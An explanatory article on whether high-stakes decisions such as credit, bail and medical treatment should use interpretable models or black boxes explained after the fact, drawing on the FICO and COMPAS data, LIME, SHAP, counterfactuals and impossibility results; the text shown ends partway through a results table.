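# Interpretable models or explained black boxes in high-stakes decisions

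## What counts as a black box, an explanation and an interpretable model

An interpretable model is a statistical model that people in its field can follow from the inputs to the prediction without a second model to explain it. A black box is a model they cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Courts, hospitals and lenders use both kinds to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, a patient to die, or a borrower to default. Machine-learning researchers have disagreed since the 2010s about whether such institutions should use black boxes and, if so, on what terms.

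### One loan application, scored twice

FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released credit records from people with home-equity credit lines, marked by whether each borrower later fell 90 days or more behind. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) fitted a five-line model to these data in *FasterRisk*.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Credit bureau's risk estimate is 79 or lower | +3 |
| Credit bureau's risk estimate is 70 or lower | +3 |
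| 12 or fewer satisfactory accounts | +2 |
| Months since last credit inquiry: zero, or missing | +2 |
| Months since last credit inquiry: missing | −4 |

A second small table turns the total into a risk of default: 24.4% for 2 points, 50.0% for 5, 75.5% for 8, 86.8% for 10. Imagine an applicant with a bureau estimate of 68, twenty satisfactory accounts and a credit inquiry this month. The points are 3, 3 and 2, which makes 8, and the risk is 75.5%. If the lender refuses, the reasons are on the card, and the applicant can work out with a pencil that without the recent inquiry the total would have been 6 and the risk 59.3%. (These risks are far above what a bank would see. Half the borrowers in the data are bad ones, which Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, put down to how FICO sampled them.)

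Now suppose the lender scores the same application by gradient boosting, a method that sums hundreds or thousands of small decision trees. Each tree sorts the applicant by a few yes-or-no questions and raises or lowers the score slightly. Anyone can read one tree, but nobody can read the sum of several hundred, because the effect of a recent inquiry depends on the applicant's other answers and is spread over many trees.

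In the United States, Regulation B requires creditors to give specific reasons for a refusal or to tell applicants of their right to ask for them, and the reasons must relate to factors that the lender actually considered or scored. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a bank that uses a black box might offer: the feature that mattered most according to a local approximation of the model, the change that would have reversed the decision, or a sentence that a loan officer writes after the fact. Each is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a black box's predictions that is produced afterwards and comes from outside the model.

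Whoever produces such an account makes choices that can change the answer. Sudjianto and Burakov trained a boosted model on simulated credit records and explained its refusals by comparing each declined applicant with others who had narrowly passed. One declined applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of those who had narrowly passed, late payment was the leading reason. It contributed 1.87 to the gap in log odds (the logarithm of the odds of default, the scale on which the model adds up its trees), while use of credit contributed −0.07. When they compared the same applicant with people who had narrowly passed with more similar records, all including late payments, late payment contributed 0.61 and use of credit 1.14, making heavy borrowing the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov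 chose this case because the swing was so large, but switching comparison groups changed the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants. The official commentary on Regulation B describes more than one acceptable comparison.

### Two ways to be a black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes models that are black boxes because they are complex from those that are black boxes because they are secret. The boosted ensemble is so complex that readers wouldn't understand it even if the lender published every tree. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It seems to be a black box only because it is secret. Experts designed it from surveys, without machine learning. It takes in more than 130 factors, but judging from its documentation,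 Rudin thinks people could understand the model if the owner disclosed it.

A model can be a black box because it is complicated or because it is secret, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to check it from outside. Outsiders at least know which variables go into a complicated public model and can probe its parts, but they may not even be able to run a simple secret one. Secrecy also gives the owner a motive to complicate a very simple model, since a competitor could reconstruct it from its outputs.

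Faithfulness is how closely an explanation of a black box matches what the model computes. A faithful explanation has to do more than reproduce the model's predictions. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race. The resulting explanation, that this person will be arrested because they are black, would describe a calculation the original model never made. Rudin would rather call such accounts summaries of predictions. The question of faithfulness does not arise for the five-line card, because the card is the calculation. Neither a card nor an explanation establishes what causes the outcome, though. For example, the card's two points for a recent inquiry do not show that inquiries cause default.

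### Stakes and data

A high-stakes decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This definition roughly follows the wording of the European Union's data-protection law on automated decisions. The usual examples are decisions about bail, parole, medical treatment and credit.

Much of the data used in high-stakes decisions is tabular, with one row per case and columns that are meaningful on their own, such as age or income. A single pixel of an X-ray has no such meaning, and the debate is different for images.

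Developers fit a model on training data, which are past cases with known outcomes, and evaluate it on test data, which are past cases they held back, usually at random. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a good result on such a test covers only new cases of the same sort. It doesn't guarantee that the model will work for an applicant pool that has changed, or for borrowers who have learned to improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before.

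### The models in outline

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. A rule list is a chain of if-then-else rules, read from the top until one applies. Rudin gives a three-rule example that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

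A scoring system adds up a few small whole-number points and turns the total into a risk, as the loan card does. Such cards are much older than machine learning. Liu and colleagues trace them to an early parole score that gave each prisoner between 0 and 21 points, and to the 1952 Apgar score for newborns. Software that searches the data for the best small card or list is newer, and this search is harder to compute than it sounds.

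Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The loan card is a logistic regression with few features and round weights. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve, so that risk can, for example, fall with age up to 40 and then rise. It still adds the results, and a reader can plot each curve. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM fitted by boosting, usually with some terms that combine two features.

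Gradient boosting, commonly implemented in XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, can combine more than two features at a time. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear step, and may have from a few hundred to many billions of weights. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, is a neural network already trained on many tables that predicts on a new one without retraining.

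*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) illustrates the difference between an interpretable model and an explained black box. The researchers could see what drove a logistic regression's predictions of credit risk by reading its coefficients, but for XGBoost they had to run SHAP, a separate method that divides each prediction into one contribution per feature.

### Measuring accuracy, and its ceiling

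The usual measure of accuracy for such models is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a model assigns five borrowers default risks of 80%, 60%, 40%, 30% and 10%, and the borrowers at 80% and 40% default. Pairing each defaulter with each of the three borrowers who repay makes six pairs. The model ranks the defaulter higher in every pair except one, where the defaulter is at 40% and the repayer is at 60%. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order, so if the model halved every risk, the AUC would stay the same even though the lender would badly misjudge its losses.

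No model predicts perfectly on data of this kind, because some variation in the outcome, called noise, cannot be predicted from the recorded features. For example, two people may have identical credit records, but one loses a job the next year and defaults while the other repays. Every model, however complex, gives them the same score, which is too low for one or too high for the other.

With real data, nobody knows how much of the error is noise, but in a simulation one can find out. Sudjianto and Burakov wrote the formula for default, so they could rank their simulated applicants by the true odds. Across five runs, that ranking had an AUC of 0.865 to 0.870. Their boosted model had an AUC of 0.863 to 0.869, so a better model could have improved on it very little.

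### Why interpretability comes in degrees

No comparable number exists for interpretability. Lipton argues that the word covers several ideas. Simulatability means that a person can take in the whole model at once and work through it by hand. Decomposability means that a person can make sense of each part separately. Algorithmic transparency means only that a person can understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it settles on a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) places small decision trees under simulatability, and linear models and GAMs under decomposability.

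A model's family does not guarantee that it is transparent, however. Lipton notes that a very deep tree or a linear model with thousands of features may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability also requires inputs that mean something to the reader. The loan card is less transparent than it looks because two of its five lines rest on the credit bureau's own risk estimate, and the card does not show how the bureau calculated it.

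In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started from a loan-default model consisting of a single equation that multiplies 42 features, each raised to its own power. The equation is fully visible but close to useless to a reader, so they simplified it step by step. Cutting it to about seven features barely changed its score (0.886 against 0.885) on a measure for rare outcomes where guessing scores about 0.10. Keeping only the direction of each effect ("total payment is low") lowered the score to 0.642, and replacing the values with yes-or-no conditions worth points lowered it to 0.329. They fixed nearly every cut-off at the median and did not look for better ones, so the last drop does not show how well scorecards perform in general.

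Readers did not agree on the best form either. In a survey of 34 people, Lumadjeng and colleagues found that finance and risk staff preferred the plain directional rule in 57% of their choices, while AI researchers preferred the point-based forms in 72% of theirs. The groups were small, and nobody used the models to make a real decision.

Rudin accepts that no single definition of interpretability fits every purpose and describes a spectrum instead. At one end are models in which a person can see how all the variables work together, and at the other are models with one light constraint, such as a rule that predicted risk must never fall as debts rise. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints that make it easier for people to understand, with each field choosing its own constraints. It adds that many problems do not require such a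 model. Billa and colleagues compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets by accuracy and training time, but did not measure interpretability because there is no accepted way to do so. A claim that interpretable models match black boxes therefore means little unless it specifies which models it covers and who is supposed to understand them.

### Three positions

Rudin and others hold that institutions should replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions with interpretable models, which are usually about as accurate on data with meaningful features. Others would keep the complex model wherever it predicts better and explain its outputs afterwards. Lipton observes that this doesn't reduce predictive performance. A third group would judge a model by its performance in tests, whether or not anyone can understand how it works.

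## The case for replacing black boxes with interpretable models

The best-known case for interpretable models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, who circulated a version in 2018 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. Rudin disputes a common belief among people who build predictive models, that a model has to be complicated to predict well. The statistician Leo Breiman defended that belief in 2001, and a critic from the credit industry promptly challenged him.

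### Breiman and Hoadley

Breiman (2001) gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest, which takes a majority vote among perhaps 100 trees grown with some randomness in each, got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten datasets compared, though the gap varied a lot. On a dataset of letters of the alphabet, the forest's error rate was 3.4% and the tree's was 12.4%. On one about diabetes, the rates were 24.2% and 25.3%. Breiman concluded that accuracy generally requires complex methods, and advised statisticians to get the accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

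In a comment printed alongside Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac (now FICO) described building a scorecard from 36 characteristics of borrowers. He cut each characteristic into ranges, gave each range its own weight, and fitted the weights by logistic regression. Every version that used between 27 and 36 characteristics did equally well on the test sample, so he kept the smallest, which had 162 weights. He assumed it must be missing combinations of characteristics and tried adding adjustments for particular groups of customers, but nothing helped. The scorecard still slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had earlier trained on the same data. Hoadley added that he could not claim this would work for every dataset.

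Breiman answered that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception. In credit rating, he wrote, accuracy comes first and interpretability "can be finessed". His example was a money manager who picked stocks with large neural networks, fitted decision trees to the networks' outputs, and showed the trees to clients to keep them happy. Breiman saw no problem with these post-hoc explanations.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) revisits this exchange and sides with Hoadley. On her reading, Breiman's "simple" models were only linear models and trees grown by CART, a program he co-wrote in 1984. CART chooses one split at a time and never checks whether another tree of the same size would do better, so a poor CART tree doesn't show that every small tree is poor. Linear models can't fit the curves that a GAM can. Rudin also separates problems with a definite answer,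 such as which letter an image shows, from those with noisy outcomes, where she holds that Hoadley's result is the norm.

The criticism of CART is fair, but Hoadley's anecdote is weak evidence for such a general claim. He gave no accuracy figures for either model. His scorecard is also readable only in the sense that one can inspect each of its 162 weights, and nobody could hold them all in mind at once.

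### Accuracy on tabular data

The first premise of Rudin's 2019 argument is that complex and simple methods usually predict about equally well on tabular data with meaningful features, once analysts have prepared the data properly. She thinks that the settings of a single algorithm often matter more than the choice between algorithms. She attributes the impression that complex methods predict better to publishing habits. Reviewers reject papers that report no gain, so researchers pick datasets that suit their new method and tune it harder than the old one. Her main example of this impression is a graph in a 2016 funding call from DARPA, the American defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The graph's axes have no units, and its curve isn't based on data.

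In 2018, FICO ran a contest on the same home-equity credit records as the loan card above. It asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it, evidently not expecting an interpretable model to compete. Rudin's team entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won the contest's FICO Recognition Prize. She and Joanna Radin discussed the contest in a 2019 article, where they asked why people use black boxes when they don't need to. Rudin reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on these data. But that report comes from a member of a winning team, and her own group also ran the newer experiments on FICO data that she cites in support.

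### Reading a model to improve the data

Comparisons of this kind hold the dataset fixed, but in practice analysts revise the data as they go. Rudin's second premise is that they revise it better when they can understand the model, and that interpretability can therefore raise accuracy.

The evidence comes from a project that Rudin joined in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The records included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and accounts of electrical cables going back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and boosting did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments led the team to correct the dataset and drop false assumptions about how the records were produced. According to Rudin, this improved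 accuracy where changing the algorithm had not. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse and used features the team had constructed during the project.

Rudin gives no figure for the improvement. The project shows that a team that starts with a black box, and never fits a model its experts can read, may miss data errors that reduce accuracy more than the choice of algorithm does. This conclusion is weaker than the one Rudin draws, because a team could use a readable model to clean its data and then train a black box on the clean version. Rudin also accepts using black boxes during development to check what accuracy is attainable.

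### What users of a score need to know

Rudin also argues that a post-hoc explanation can't fully make up for opacity, because an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. She adds that people who act on a score have to combine it with what they know that isn't in the database.

The recidivism scores that courts get from COMPAS ignore the current charge. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a defendant charged with kidnapping who had no recorded prior crimes and scored 1 out of 10, the lowest possible score. A judge is supposed to allow for the charge, but may not know that the score leaves it out. Even a judge who knows this can't tell how much a given score already reflects age or past arrests, and so can't tell how much to adjust it for the charge or anything else.

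In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of COMPAS in sentencing, partly because the score was only advisory. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett pointed out that the judge understands the secret calculation no better than the defence does (recounted in Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*).

### COMPAS and a three-rule list

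COMPAS dates from 1998, and courts had used it on more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Its owner, equivant, was formerly called Northpointe. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida, and reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

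Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used the same records to find out whether a very small model could do as well. Their program, CORELS, searches for the rule list with the best balance of accuracy and length. The three rules described earlier are one of its results:

| Check in this order | Arrest within two years? |
|---|---|
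| 1. Aged 18 to 20 and male | Yes |
| 2. Aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences | Yes |
| 3. More than three prior offences | Yes |
| 4. Anyone else | No |

The first rule gives a yes for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but a no for a woman of the same age and record. Many people would object to that, and they can because the rule is visible.

Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts. For each part, they fitted a list to the other nine and tested it on the one left out. The ten lists were much like the one above and were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of arrest. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between parts, so the two were about equally accurate. Reducing COMPAS to a yes or no discards some of its information, since it sorts people into ten grades and the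 list sorts them into two.

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reports that a linear formula with two features, age and the number of prior convictions, performed nearly the same as COMPAS. Farid told Route Fifty that more complicated algorithms never improved on this formula, which suggested to him that the data held no further signal (*A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People*, 2018).

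Equivant, which owns COMPAS, criticized the test but did not dispute that the simpler formula was about as accurate as COMPAS. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company suggested that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested their formula on the same sample, which can inflate accuracy. This effect is small for a formula with only two features, and Angelino and colleagues tested on held-back records. Equivant then cited the near-equal accuracy as further confirmation that COMPAS predicts well.

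### The dispute over race

Both COMPAS and the rule lists wrongly predicted arrest more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, and they more often failed to predict arrest for white defendants who were arrested again. The rule lists make a likely reason visible because they use only age, sex and prior offences. In the Broward records, Black defendants were younger on average than white defendants and had more prior offences (an average of 4.4 against 2.6). In one run CORELS could also use race, but none of the best lists included it.

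ProPublica also claimed that race was linked to COMPAS scores even among people of similar age and criminal history. Its regression assumed that the score changes with age in a straight line, as the formula in COMPAS's own guide implies. Rudin and colleagues checked this against the lowest score at each age. These minimum scores would lie on a straight line if the formula were right, but they lay on a bent line that was steepest among the young. ProPublica's regression could therefore have attributed some of the effect of age to race. After the researchers subtracted their estimate of the age effect, adding race to a boosted model barely improved its predictions of the rest of the score, reducing the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, had already concluded that ProPublica's statistics were faulty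 and did not show bias.

Rudin and colleagues could not settle the matter either, because they lacked the answers to many of the survey questions behind the score. The company later replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description. Outsiders had argued for years about the score's equation, which the company could have published.

### Mistakes on the form

Rudin also argues that complicated models go wrong in use because someone has to type in so many facts. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a form with *n* entries has no mistakes with probability 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

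| Entries | Forms with at least one mistake |
|---|---|
| 130, roughly the whole COMPAS questionnaire | 73% |
| 26, the questions behind its violence score | 23% |
| 3, for the rule list | 3% |

The example in the first row made the argument famous, but it overstates the problem. Most of the questionnaire assesses what help a person needs and has no effect on the risk scores. equivant says the risk assessment has only six inputs. Rudin and colleagues conceded in 2020 that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 variables. Both counts may be right, because some inputs are subscales that each combine several answers. The 1% error rate is also an assumption, and many mistakes would leave the score unchanged.

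People also make errors with short scoring forms. The Public Safety Assessment is a published score with nine factors, and Angelino and colleagues note that officials have miscalculated it in serious criminal cases.

A mistake is harder to correct when the calculation is secret. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, noticed an error on his COMPAS form only after the authorities had denied him parole. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed, because he had no way to show that the error had affected his score.

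### A weak opponent

Rodríguez needed someone to rerun the calculation with the wrong answer corrected. Publishing the formula would have allowed that, however complicated it was. Much of the case against COMPAS is likewise about secrecy rather than complexity. The company has described COMPAS as a logistic regression with a few transformed variables. If so, the Broward County comparison was between two simple models, one public and one secret, and the result can't show that simple models perform as well as complex ones.

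Angelino and colleagues did run complex methods on the same records, including random forests and AdaBoost, an early form of boosting. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. This is better evidence, but they left these methods on their default settings and gave them features already converted to yes-or-no conditions, which may have reduced their accuracy. Rudin criticizes other researchers for putting similarly little effort into the simple models they test. Farid's failure to improve on two features is stronger evidence, because he was trying to build a better model and had no interpretable method to promote.

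All of these results rest on records from one county, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The records also have faults. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an important error in the files ProPublica compiled to study rearrest within two years. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues criticise the routine use of this dataset as a benchmark without regard to the complexities of criminal justice.

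Rudin and colleagues also cite studies from elsewhere, by Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2017) and by Tollenaar and van der Heijden (2013, 2019), in which complex methods again failed to beat simple rules or hand-built logistic regressions. The claim of equal accuracy therefore looks sound for predicting rearrest. However, rearrest is very hard to predict from the available records, so equal accuracy there is weak evidence about problems where the features are more informative.

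### The burden of proof

Rudin concludes that anyone who wants to use a black box for a high-stakes decision should first have to show that no interpretable model does as well, and she would make a version of this requirement law. An interpretable model can take more computing and expert time to build, but she replies that a flawed model deciding about people's liberty or health would be worse. She also says that she has worked on many high-stakes problems in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, and has never found one that needed a complete black box.

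That record covers only the problems one researcher took on, but the burden of proof doesn't depend on finding the same result everywhere. A black box that really predicts better would meet that burden, and an organisation that has never fitted a good interpretable model doesn't know whether its own black box would. The argument also doesn't require anyone to adopt the three rules from Broward County. Rudin and colleagues say explicitly that they don't recommend using them, and that such a list is valuable because people can see what it computes and criticise it.

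The proposal is less clear about what counts as an interpretable rival. If each field sets its own definition, as Rudin wants, Hoadley's scorecard of 162 weights and the three-rule list could both qualify. A defendant could check the list in a few seconds but would need software and some training to understand the scorecard.

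## The case for keeping the black box and explaining it

Suppose a hospital has fitted good interpretable models and its black box still predicts better. Without the black box, the hospital would misdiagnose more patients, so it might prefer to keep it and use a separate method to explain its predictions. Each patient then gets reasons for their own prediction, which most would find more useful than a description of the whole model. The explanation method works on any model, so the hospital can swap a random forest for a neural network without changing the form of the explanations doctors receive.

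Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, added that explanations can expose faults that accuracy tests miss. They trained a black box to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. Explaining one prediction showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out posts came from the same collection, so testing on them did not reveal the problem.

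### LIME

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. To explain a prediction, an analyst runs four steps:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a post.
2. Have the black box score every copy.
3. Give each copy an importance of exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original and the analyst chooses *σ*. Copies far from the original then count for almost nothing.
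4. Fit a linear model to the black box's scores, allowing it only a few features.

LIME explains a prediction with the coefficients of a linear model fitted to the black box's scores on altered copies of the input. It only needs to query the black box. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. But if the scores are highly nonlinear even among copies close to the original, no linear model will fit them well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the copies and reporting it to the user.

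### SHAP

SHAP divides the gap between one person's score and the average score among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the division rule from game theory, where Shapley values share out a payoff among players who earned it together. The attribution to feature *i* is

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

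Here *F* is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out *i*. The quantity *v*(*S*) is the average score when the features in *S* keep this person's values and the rest vary. The second bracket is therefore how much that average changes when we learn this person's value for feature *i*. The first bracket weights these changes so that the sum is their average over every order in which we could learn the features.

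Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each feature one number and add them up, only SHAP has three properties. The attributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect in every combination of features. The proof is a good argument for SHAP over other ways of dividing the credit, but it doesn't settle which comparison group should determine how the remaining features vary. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, that choice changed the leading reason for many declined applicants.

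### Two models with the same explanation

Even with that choice fixed, SHAP values for one person do not determine the model. Suppose a score depends on two independent features, each present in half the population, and is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.25. For a person with both, learning that the first feature is present raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.5 if the second is still unknown, and from 0.5 to 1 if the second is already known. These increases of 0.25 and 0.5 average 0.375, which is the first feature's SHAP value. The second feature also gets 0.375 by symmetry, and 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1, the person's score.

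The additive score 0.75(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) − 0.5 also averages 0.25. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, each attribution is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. For the same person, that is 0.75 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.375 again.

| Features present | Score that needs both | Additive score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0 | 0.25 |
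| Neither | 0 | −0.5 |

If this person lost one feature, the score would fall to 0 under one model and to 0.25 under the other. Subtracting the feature's SHAP value of 0.375 would give 0.625, which is wrong under both. Explanations for other people would distinguish the models. For a person with only the first feature, SHAP gives that feature 0.125 under the first model and 0.375 under the second, but a patient or borrower normally receives only one explanation.

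### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a person's record that would have produced a different result. For example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 might be told that they would have got it on £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people affected by automated decisions understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

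They find one by searching for an altered record *x*′ that minimises *λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′). The first term penalises missing the desired score *y*′, and the second penalises distance from the real record *x*. They raise *λ* until the score is close enough. They measure distance by adding up the changes to the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, which favours changing only a few features.

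One test of counterfactual explanations used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. For one Black student with an exam score of 28, the network would have predicted an average grade if the score had been 33.5 and the student's race had been recorded as white. This showed that the network depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model ignores it, because many other changes to the inputs may produce the same result. Counterfactuals also depend on how the search measures distance from the original data. With a cruder measure, it proposed unrealistic grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6.

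Unlike a LIME coefficient, a counterfactual is easy to verify by running the model on the altered record. But it describes only the model. For example, an applicant who raises their income by changing jobs will also have spent less time with their current employer, and the new application may be rejected for that reason.

### When explanations disagree

Two explanation methods applied to the same prediction often give different reasons for it. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

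The researchers then compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on the COMPAS records and on 1,000 German loan applications. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger on the loan data, which have 20 features, and the neural networks produced at least as much disagreement as logistic regression. When the researchers showed data scientists conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted not knowing what to do.

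*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular explanation methods all approximate the black box in a neighbourhood around a case, but differ in how they define that neighbourhood and measure error. It also proves that no method can be best for every neighbourhood, so two conflicting explanations may both be right about different neighbourhoods. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but a borrower who receives a list of "reasons" doesn't know which neighbourhood it describes.

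*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the black box so that different explanation methods agree more. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is right, and a developer who trains for agreement is already constraining the model to make it easier to explain. Earlier research cited by Krishna and colleagues showed that explanations can also be made to hide what a model relies on.

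### Impossibility results

The two-feature example is a small case of a general theorem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and which treat each feature separately when the model is additive. SHAP has both properties and LIME does not. Suppose someone uses a feature's attribution to choose between two descriptions of the model's behavior near the person being scored, for instance that the score rises with income or that it falls. Under the theorem, the worst-case chance of choosing correctly when the first description is true and the worst-case chance when the second is true add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves.

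The proof works because SHAP compares the model's prediction for a person with its average prediction, which depends on how the model behaves far from that person. If the model is flexible enough, changing its behaviour only far from the person can give the attribution any chosen value. Neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a worst case need not be typical. They trained neural networks on eight standard tabular and image datasets, then tested how well explanation methods predicted whether raising a feature slightly would raise the score, and whether the score was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP did little better than guessing at either task. On simple tabular data, LIME and plain gradients (the slope of the score at that point) could do better, but on images no method did. These results are serious evidence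 against using SHAP to advise people on what to change, but weaker evidence against using it to describe how someone differs from the average, which is what it computes. The experiments also left out boosted trees.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much one explanation reveals about a model. They start with every model in some class that would have made the same prediction, then discard those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining set of models is less complex, using a standard measure of how well a set of models can fit random labels. SHAP passes this test for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. Counterfactuals fail for smooth functions in general but pass if the reader knows a limit on how fast the score can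 change.

So explanations are informative in this sense mainly when the model is already fairly simple, which supports Rudin's position. But this test is demanding. An applicant who learns that £45,000 would have been enough has learned something useful, even if they can infer almost nothing from it about the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues also suggest a remedy. Developers could disclose how simple or stable the model is, or give explanations that hold for a whole region around the person.

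*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed for those functions.

### Whether explanations must be wrong

Rudin concludes that every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't rely on it for any case. Anyone looking for a fault must also check two models instead of one.

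This argument works against explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but less well against explanations of a single prediction, which can be incomplete without being false. The £45,000 counterfactual is true of the lender's model, even though nobody could use it to score the next applicant. SHAP values, when computed exactly, also describe an average correctly, and the problems come from what readers infer from them.

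Leonelli (2026) raises a different objection in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. A borrower might show that the stated reason makes no sense and still not know whether the decision was wrong. The objection seems right for approximations, but it doesn't apply to a counterfactual that the lender has checked by rerunning the model.

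### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Researchers can measure how much an explanation leaves out. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned explanations into predictors and tested them on new cases. For each feature, they built a curve by averaging the SHAP values of training cases with similar values of that feature. To predict a new case, they read a value off each curve and added the values up. They fitted only a constant, so a good score had to come from the explanations.

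They used 13 real datasets, 8 with yes-or-no outcomes and 5 with numerical ones, and tuned four kinds of black box on each: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. They repeated everything on 20 random splits of the data. These are the average AUCs for the yes-or-no outcomes:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| GAM with smooth curves, fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
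| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 |

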